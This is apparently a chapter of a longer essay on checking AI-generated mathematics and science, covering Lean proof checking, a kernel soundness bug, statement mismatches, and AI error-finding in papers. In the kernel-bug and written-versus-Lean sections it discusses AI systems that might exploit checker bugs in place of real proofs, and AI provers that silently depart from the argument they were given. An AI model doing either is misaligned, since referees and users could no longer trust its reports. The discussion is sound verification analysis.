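In the discussion Rute began, Timothy Chow suggested that famous conjectures are the easier case, because many people can agree in advance on the right formal statement. A lemma in an ordinary preprint gets no such attention, and an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version matches it.

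### Compiling the code and comparing statements

Compiling a proof means having Lean process every file without errors. This takes no mathematical judgement, but it can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He soon ran out of memory and declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

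Code that compiles may still prove a different statement from the one a reader sees. One file among thousands could define "RiemannHypothesis" as 1 = 1. An author could also slip contradictory assumptions in before the theorem, which would make any statement provable.

The tool Comparator guards against this. Someone trustworthy first writes a short challenge file, which contains the formal statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem has exactly this statement and the same underlying definitions, and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. It then rechecks the proof with a kernel. The user needs to read only the challenge file and the definitions it relies on. For a famous problem, that might be a few lines on top of Mathlib.

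### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

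Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel had skipped a check on one part of the definitions of data types that contain lists or other structures made from themselves. An invalid expression in that part could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", and therefore of anything. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let the expression used in the disproof through. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

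Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week before that report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep them current. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had taken that part of the design from the official version.

The episode also shows a limit to the earlier formula for two checks. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will hardly ever miss the same honest mistake, but a system that searches for something both will accept is searching for the cases where their bugs coincide.

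In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson drew the harsher lesson that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems, such as Isabelle and HOL Light, build complicated data types out of a few basic axioms. This work is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. That answers part of Paulson's criticism, though it does not show that the kernel needs to be so complicated.

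The longer-term repair was to prove that a checker is correct. In October, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular. The proof also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler, and prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

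Software outside the kernel can also mislead a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The bug made Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was short enough to fit in a screenshot. The developers have since fixed this too.

AI systems might learn to look for such bugs instead of proving what they were asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a bet that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and experts will take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

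### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, severely tested these methods because there was no paper for referees to read. Andrew Sutherland ran checks at MIT and had most of the results by that evening, as logged in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's questions one at a time and declared full confidence in the proof.

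| Question | What the checkers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Relied on the statement already in Mathlib | Experts had vetted it before the proof existed |
| Does the code compile? | Compiled all 175,187 files; dozens of people repeated this | No errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Compared it with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools, and listed the axioms | Exact match, with only the three standard axioms |
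| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Ran the official kernel and several independent checkers | All accepted the proof |

The first answer matters most, because a mistake in the statement would have made the other three irrelevant. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. A number theorist would recognise everything except perhaps the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no finite value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention and the statement excludes that point.

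Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. They had also used their definitions of these functions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet's about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions were bad.

To test for kernel bugs, the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof object, a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains no executable code. This was a sensible precaution because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the bug that Ilunga found, and a checker written in Rust does not depend on Lean's handling of text. Nanoda accepted the export in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The older copy of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36 returned no result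 because it did not support one type of definition in the proof, which the newer version supported.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

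### What the check left unexplained

The check established that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and they can now use these without that condition. For that purpose, the proof is about as well validated as any has ever been.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge first said that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the length was 60,000 pages, much of it probably unnecessary. Someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem must first find the main ideas in the text, which Scott Aaronson expects to take years.

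Some critics object to the whole approach. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. He would not claim to know that such a result is true until he had studied the argument and convinced himself. The comparison is only partly fair, because a formal check can be rerun, unlike an eminent professor's judgement. Anyone with a computer that has 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory can rerun con-leche in under four minutes, but they still have to trust the people who designed the checker and will not understand the proof any better afterwards.

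In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, and that the Lean code therefore does not qualify. The dispute is partly about the word "proof". A result can be reliable enough to build on even if mathematicians learn very little from its proof.

Some AI proofs are easier to follow. In October mathematicians worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros of the zeta function are at least a fixed distance from one edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

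### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in two versions, a paper and a Lean proof. The theorem is that a fluid that starts out smooth, with a smooth force acting on it, can "blow up", meaning the solution breaks down after a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not follow the same argument as the paper, so it does not by itself confirm the paper's argument.

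Bastounis and colleagues begin with the example of a student who wants to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The student writes p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are at least zero. This argument has two errors. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They gave the argument to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean confirmed the theorem, which is true, but the student's argument is still wrong.

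In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma concerns an equation whose solution φ depends on a given function F. The two versions prove different bounds:

Paper: the first m derivatives of φ are at most a constant times the first m + 4 derivatives of F

Lean: the first m derivatives of φ are at most a constant times the first m + 5 derivatives of F

The difference comes from the method. Both versions add up infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in the Lean proof. Both sums are finite, but getting the fourth power takes an extra derivative, which makes the Lean bound weaker, though still strong enough for the Lean proof of the theorem. The two versions also use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure, and the Lean bound involves a quantity that the paper's does not.

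Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but referees still need to check the paper's own argument. For example, a mathematician who used the four-derivative bound in another problem would be relying on something that Lean has never checked.

The mismatch results naturally from how AI produces these proofs. The system uses the written argument as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed, and the procedure doesn't require it to report the change.

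Checking that a translation is faithful is a separate task, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that in general it is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how hard a typical paper is to check. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes once the researchers had pointed it to the right passage, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

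### What the checker has to know

Anyone who can follow technical instructions, mathematician or not, can check the logical steps by downloading the exported Riemann proof and running a checker on it. Sutherland had Claude Code run his checks. The proof was much easier to check than to produce, since finding it took Alpöge months of work with Claude.

The remaining task for a person is to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this as a great simplification, because the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. That is true of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, but much less so of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on 5,600 lines of definitions.

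The reader of a formal statement needs to know both the proof language and the mathematics. A number theorist who had never used Lean could easily overlook that its natural numbers include 0, and a Lean programmer who knew no group theory could not tell whether 200 lines of code define the right sporadic group. The reader must understand the concepts precisely but doesn't need to be able to prove the theorem, so this takes less generative expertise than deriving a result by another method.

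Two practices can reduce the reading. Before trusting a new definition, mathematicians can test its plausibility by proving familiar facts about it, much as Loeffler and Stoll did with Dirichlet's theorem. And once Mathlib's reviewers have accepted a definition, later users can rely on that review instead of repeating it. Reviewed definitions are scarce in current research, where AI systems can now write definitions much faster than people can review them.

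### Why a formal proof cannot settle an empirical claim

A proof assistant can check only what someone has expressed in mathematics. For the blood pressure trial, a statistician could prove that if the clinics assigned patients at random and the cuffs' errors average zero in both groups, then the difference between the groups' average readings will on average equal the drug's true effect. Lean could check every step of the proof. But if the cuffs in the drug group read 8 mmHg too low, the conclusion about the drug will be wrong even though the theorem is true, so someone has to test the cuffs.

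Software engineers face the same problem in a milder form. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access which data. According to Lean's website, the engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover every case, but only for the model. The evidence that the real software behaves the same way comes from testing, which can miss a case.

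The Navier–Stokes theorem is likewise about equations, not water. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so they become inaccurate at small enough scales. If a solution develops ever finer detail as it approaches a blow-up, the equations will stop describing water accurately before the blow-up occurs. Lean cannot determine when they stop being accurate, so physicists would have to find out by experiment.

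## Whether the claim checked is the claim intended

Every mode of validation can fail even when the check succeeds, because people may go on to use a different claim from the one it tested. For example, a flawless proof about the Navier–Stokes equations can still mislead someone who wants to know about water.

The checked claim matches the intended claim if it is enough, together with facts the user already has good reason to accept, to establish the intended claim. The two do not match if a formal statement is miswritten or if the quantity being estimated does not fit the user's decision. Agreement among models does not correct the mismatch if they all misread the question in the same way.

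Checking a claim cannot show that it is the claim the user intended, because the result would be the same whatever the user intended. Lean accepts a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations whether the user is a mathematician or a pump designer. At most, the way a claim passes can hint at a mismatch. For example, if a famous problem turns out to have a three-line proof, someone has probably stated the problem wrongly.

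### Right answers to the wrong problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran its AI agent Aletheia on the 700 that the site still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how the solutions fared once people had graded them:

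| Candidate solutions | Number |
|---|---|
| Graders could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Also new, as far as the team could tell | 5 |

A perfect check of correctness would have passed 63 solutions, 50 of which did not answer the intended problem. In general, if a solution that passes has probability a of being correct, and a correct solution has probability μ of answering the intended problem, then a solution that passes has probability a·μ of being what the user wanted. Here μ was 13/63, or about 0.21, and better checking of the mathematics could not have raised it.

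Most of the mismatches arose because Aletheia did not have the site's conventions and chose another valid meaning for a technical term. Others came from copying errors or omissions, on the site or in Erdős's own papers. The site copied Problem 75 accurately from Erdős's text, but that text was flawed.

In problem 728 a missing condition made the question trivial. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that

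a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!

where a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of log n. (The factorial a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a.) If a = b = n, the two sides are identical. The excess is then n, which is larger than any fixed multiple of log n once n is big enough. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, traces the trouble to the source, which had left out an upper limit on the excess.

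On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, found with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI system that writes formal proofs. As Sothanaphan recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on the website was vague, and participants in its forum decided that the proof settled only part of the problem. Once they had agreed on what Erdős must have meant, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument, and about a day later, on 6 January, Aristotle produced a formal proof of the intended version.

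### Stephen Hsu's paper with GPT-5

A mismatch is harder to see when the result is a new criterion, because there is no original wording to compare it with. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian (the mathematical object that governs how a system changes over time) does not depend on the system's current state, which makes the theory linear. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version, in which the Hamiltonian depends on the average values that measurements of the current state would give. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether theories of this kind can be compatible with relativity.

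In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, describes asking several models about a paper he wrote in 2014. GPT-5 summarised it well and then proposed the approach that became the core of a new paper on the same subject. Hsu had one model generate each research step and a separate one verify it, with GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max doing much of the work. He also checked the paper himself, and *Physics Letters B* accepted it after peer review. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he compared AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

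GPT-5's idea starts from the fact that relativity has no single correct way to slice spacetime into successive moments. An equation due to Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger moves a slice forward one small region at a time. If two regions are too far apart for light to pass between them, the order in which they move should not matter. The paper works out what this requires of a nonlinear theory and applies the resulting criterion to three models.

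Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the criterion tests for something else. He compared the nonlinear models with similar linear ones. A Hamiltonian is local if its contribution at each point involves only that point.

| | Local Hamiltonian | Nonlocal Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Passes | Fails |
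| Nonlinear theory | Passes, if operations at distant points can happen in either order | Fails |

The verdict changes with locality but not with linearity. Hsu's paper had tried only the bottom row.

A local nonlinear theory can still conflict with relativity, as Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski found around 1990. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite. Under a local law of Weinberg's type, Bob's particle turns about the vertical axis at a rate proportional to its average vertical spin, in a direction that depends on the sign of that average. Until Alice measures, the average is zero, so his particle doesn't turn. If she measures along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, Bob's particle at once has a definite spin along the same axis, either up and to the right or down and to the left. These two spins turn in opposite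 directions, so after a quarter turn both lean towards the back of the room. Bob will then find the spin pointing backwards about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if Alice had done nothing. By choosing whether to measure her particles in a batch of pairs, Alice could send a message faster than light.

Hsu's paper acknowledges that Weinberg's local model passes if operations at distant points can happen in either order. It then argues that nonlinear evolution destroys this property, so the model fails. Oppenheim considers that step unwarranted. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, thinks the argument shows only that the property might fail, and Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the property survives.

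In a reply to Oppenheim, Hsu pointed out that the criterion rejects a recent model that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed to prevent faster-than-light influences. Hsu suggested that the new conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Kajuri partly agrees, since the nonlocality in that model is well hidden and a test that exposes it could be useful. But Kajuri found that GPT-5 had overlooked a result from the late 1990s by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which implies that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation is not well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas the criterion needs only small steps.

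Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "compatible with relativity", which covers two claims: that the equation gives the same answer however one slices spacetime, and that nobody can send a signal faster than light. Diósi accepts that local nonlinear theories satisfy the first claim and attributes faster-than-light signals to the way measurement works. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, build a nonlinear theory in which a measurement changes quantum states only where light from it could have arrived, and they show that this prevents such signals. GPT-5's criterion concerns the first claim, so passing it does not guarantee that a theory rules out faster-than-light signals.

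Oppenheim did not see the mismatch immediately either. In his first post about the paper, superposer's *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he complained that the paper answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier, and he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. He added the more serious objection after a closer look. He asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them found the problem until he pointed to it. Applying the criterion to one linear, nonlocal theory would have exposed the problem in a few lines, while checking the algebra more carefully would not have helped much.

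### An audit of ten results from OpenAI

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) collected 18 assessments that together cover all ten chapters of the manuscript. They report that no confirmed substantive error remains in a principal result.

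Their audit separates three things that readers easily run together:

- The formal theorem is the statement that Lean checked.
- The published theorem is the one that the manuscript states and argues for.
- The advertised achievement is what people say the work accomplished, including how new and important it is.

Checking the formal theorem against the published one means judging whether they say the same thing. Judging the advertised achievement also requires knowing what other mathematicians had already done, which no proof can show. OpenAI's first announcement said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists disputed this for two of the most exciting results. One proved the existence of non-sofic groups, which simpler groups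 cannot approximate in a particular way, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The other was about packing spheres in high dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Miller said that it relied, without proper credit, on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written. The dispute was about credit, and neither theorem was in doubt. OpenAI changed the wording of the announcement.

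Later research can also support a different claim from the one being checked. OpenAI's fourth chapter disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, about groups and the algebras built from them, by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. An independent paper soon gave one pair of counterexamples. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's argument has a flaw, but the independent paper does not confirm OpenAI's infinite family. The seventh chapter, on how hard it is to find the nearest point of a lattice, has better support because a later paper proves a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions.

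In one case the reviewers checked the wrong claim. The sixth chapter concerns players who play many copies of a quantum game at once. In an early review, the reviewers objected that a condition in the proof was reversed. The condition involved the probability of losing a game, which the manuscript wrote as the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewers read it as the probability of winning. Their objection made sense for the altered formula, but they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

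The eighth chapter is about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. In one assessment, the recommendation was minor revisions. In the other, it was major revisions, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed for a reader to check independently. Neither assessment found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", meaning the checking was not deep enough to support a judgement either way. Since Lean accepted the formal theorem, the main doubt is about the published argument.

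The audit has serious limits. The people who wrote it also organised the project and wrote some of the assessments, including the mistaken objection, so they are not independent of the work they summarise. The 18 documents do not represent 18 separate reviewers. Three chapters had only one assessment each, and some reviewers accepted difficult steps without rederiving them. Nobody reconstructed all ten proofs. The result is reassuring, but the Lean proofs are much stronger evidence that the theorems are true. The audit is more useful for showing what those proofs do not settle.

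### Listing the steps between the two claims

A user can look for a mismatch by writing down the claim a reader will act on, what the check establishes, and every step that connects them. Suppose a university deciding whether to fund research on sofic groups has heard that AI found a non-sofic group after a decade without progress. The check established that Lean accepted a proof of a particular formal statement.

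| Step from the check to the intended claim | What it takes to judge the step |
|---|---|
| Lean's definition of "sofic" is the usual one | Knowledge of group theory and Lean |
| The published theorem says the same as the formal one | Knowledge of group theory and Lean |
| The theorem answers the question that group theorists were asking | Knowledge of the concept and why it matters |
| Nobody had made progress for a decade | Knowledge of the field's history |

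The last step fails, and it may matter most for this decision, because investing in a field that was already advancing is different from investing in one that was stuck.

For each step, it helps to look for a case where the checked claim is true but the intended claim is false. For problem 728, that case is a = b = n, and for GPT-5's criterion, it is Weinberg's local model. Finding such cases requires understanding the concepts well, but not necessarily being able to produce the result.

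Models can already supply some of the history. Eight of Aletheia's 13 meaningful solutions had precedents in the literature. Aletheia found five of these precedents itself, while in the other three cases it solved the problem afresh and people found the precedent later. One of these three, problem 397, closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese mathematics competition, as Liu also notes. Another was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were solving an Erdős problem, so a search for the problem's name would not find it. Feng and colleagues say that their experts found it harder to look for earlier solutions than to check the proofs, and that formal verification cannot help with this search.

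The evidence on concepts is less encouraging, but it is thin and about a year old. GPT-5.1 missed that the criterion in Hsu's paper tested for the wrong property, although it did notice that the paper added nothing new. All three of Oppenheim's models recognised the flaw once he had explained it, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because models often agree with whatever a user suggests. Better instructions would fix some mismatches. Aletheia might have avoided many of its misreadings if the team had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Newer models may also be much better at spotting an odd definition or a missing condition, but users still have to tell them what the result is for. The university in the example would have to say that it cares about the decade without progress.

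## Which checks can be handed to other tools

Users can hand over some of the checking to a tool once they have told it what the result is for. A check has four steps: choosing it, carrying it out, reading the outcome and deciding what to do about it. For the faulty merge that turned a table of 10 patients into 40 rows, these steps are thinking of counting the rows, counting them, recognising that 40 is too many, and deciding whether to repair the code or discard the analysis. A computer can count the rows instantly, but checks seldom fail at that step.

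### The four jobs in each mode

In the table, "yes" means tools can already do the job reliably, and "partly" means they do it well in some cases but need supervision. "By rule" means a tool can apply a rule that a person has set. Some of the evidence is a year or more old, so a few of the "partly" marks may be too cautious.

| Mode | Choose | Carry out | Read | Decide | Evidence | Skill left to a person |
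|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Partly | Yes | Partly | By rule | Claude Code completed 93 per cent of reproduction tasks in social science, but three models missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation | Finding the step where two derivations part |
| Plausibility check | Partly | Yes | Partly | By rule | PoseBusters tests molecules automatically but can report a collision where a ligand is properly bound to a metal ion | Knowing when each law applies |
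| Independent experiment | Partly | Partly | Partly | By rule | A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, but its software took disordered crystals for ordered ones | Laboratory practice, choosing controls |
| Statistical testing | Partly | Yes | Partly | By rule | Experts supported 47 of 55 data analyses by Kosmos but only 11 of 19 interpretations | Knowing how the data arose and which quantity matters |
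| Formal proof | Partly | Yes | Yes | By rule | Several checkers accepted the Riemann proof, but 13 per cent of OpenAI's Lean files omitted the paper's main theorem | Reading the formal statement |

A-Lab, for example, used a threshold of 50 per cent purity to decide whether to try another recipe, but its designers chose that threshold. Someone who needed a purer powder would want a higher threshold, and X-ray measurements can't show how pure the powder needs to be.

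In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues separate choosing a check from carrying it out. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. Two of the reviewers were the same agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, with the same tools, but one received a single sentence asking for a referee report and the other received detailed instructions on what to check.

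The agent found 29 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers with the short request and 61 per cent with the detailed instructions. With the short request, it read each paper and replied without writing any code. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts, but it still never downloaded a cited paper or used the computer algebra program, although both were available. A user who just types "check this paper" may therefore get much less checking than the agent can do.

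### How well AI systems find errors in research

In 2025 Son, Hong and colleagues released SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21 per cent of the errors. That figure is now out of date, but it is still cited as current, for example in *The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 proposal for deciding which AI-generated claims to check first.

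Newer systems do far better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT. The papers contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors. The full tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the harder ones, found 26. In one paper, the single request accepted a false claim, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

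The detection rates of 21 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, so they do not show that detection rose that much in a year. SPOT as a whole contains many errors of other kinds, such as duplicated figures, and its original grader required exact keyword matches, while the new one accepted any equivalent description. The errors were also public, and Google's tool, which searches the web to weed out invented references, could have found one through a retraction notice. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes another test of AI reviewers, notes that a reviewer cannot directly find planted errors by searching online.

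The 26 successes also do not show how many false warnings came with them. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists 10 possible errors each time and has a 10 per cent chance of including a critical one. A person who runs it 10 times will have to read about 100 warnings to find one that matters.

Authors at two computer science conferences tried an earlier version of the tool before submitting their papers. Of the 733 who answered a survey at the machine learning conference, 35 per cent said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At the theory conference, 12 per cent of 124 respondents said the same. But only 65 per cent of respondents at the machine learning conference and 56 per cent at the theory conference rated the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply, though someone who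 spent an hour fixing a proof had good reason to believe the error was real.

Zubeldia and colleagues report more detailed results. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that five of their reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, their own system, combines several language models with computer algebra, Python scripts and compulsory reading of cited papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
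|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Claude Code, short request | 9 | 42 | 19 | 44 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |

Skepthical's lead is largest for citations, where it read the cited papers and the others mostly relied on memory. On the machine learning papers, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems better, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81 per cent of all errors and Skepthical found 77. More concise instructions brought GPT-5.5 within two points of Skepthical on astrophysics, so anyone who writes good instructions may get much of the benefit of a specialised system. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

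For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of warnings on unaltered copies of the papers were clearly false. Warnings about mathematics were much less reliable. For the leading systems, 30 per cent of these warnings were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. A user who cannot follow the mathematics would have no good way to tell which warnings to ignore.

### Masullo's 940-page draft

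AI error-finding had a public trial on 20 November 2026, when Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft on a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. Vakil wrote in his *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the draft was "so far looking good" after months of examination by the mathematician Brian Conrad. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing it, but Vakil now asked readers to check it quickly and fill any small gaps.

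The reports Torres recounts of problems found using AI reached Vakil within about eight hours. A person reading the whole draft in that time would have had about 30 seconds per page. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

The episode is good evidence that AI has sped up the first reading of a very long proof, but weaker evidence of how accurate that reading is. The early news accounts don't give the number of problems or how serious they were. People whose models found nothing, or raised only false warnings, had little reason to write to Vakil. A Chinese news report, 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), adds that Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps and had wanted another year to deal with them, so some of the warnings may have been about gaps they already knew.

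Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the same day, cannot show that Masullo's draft is correct either. Masullo's theorem covers a wider range of functions, and the argument for it could be faulty even if the theorem is true. Mathematicians still have to read the reported problems and decide whether each is a misunderstanding, a gap that Masullo can fill or a fatal error.

### Measuring a checker with planted errors

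Someone who cannot follow how a checker works can still measure it by planting errors in a copy of the work and counting how many it finds. Suppose that a research group plants 10 errors in a manuscript. An AI reviewer finds 6 of them, together with 9 genuine errors that nobody had noticed. If the reviewer finds genuine errors at the same rate as planted ones, then

genuine errors ≈ 9 ÷ (6/10) = 15

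and about 15 − 9 = 6 genuine errors are still hidden. The group can conclude that the manuscript is not ready, although someone has to confirm that the 9 errors are real.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. Finding 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 31 to 83 per cent, which would leave 2 to 20 genuine errors hidden. If the reviewer had found 60 out of 100, the estimate would narrow to about 4 to 9 hidden genuine errors. Planting 100 errors in one manuscript would make it unreadable, so it is better to spread them over several copies or papers. Zubeldia and colleagues put four in each copy.

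The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer finds only 30 per cent of real errors, its 9 discoveries imply 30 in total, with 21 still hidden. Real errors are likely to be harder to find because they have already survived the author's own checks, while planted ones have not. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also warns that errors planted by a language model may be of a kind that other language models easily notice.

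Planted changes that are not actually errors can distort the estimate the other way. In that paper's audit, only 82.5 per cent of the planted changes were valid errors. If 2 of the group's 10 planted changes were harmless and the reviewer rightly ignored them, the reviewer found 6 out of 8, and the estimate falls to 12 genuine errors, with 3 hidden. A group could avoid some of these problems by planting mistakes its members made in earlier drafts, but it would have to keep a record of them.

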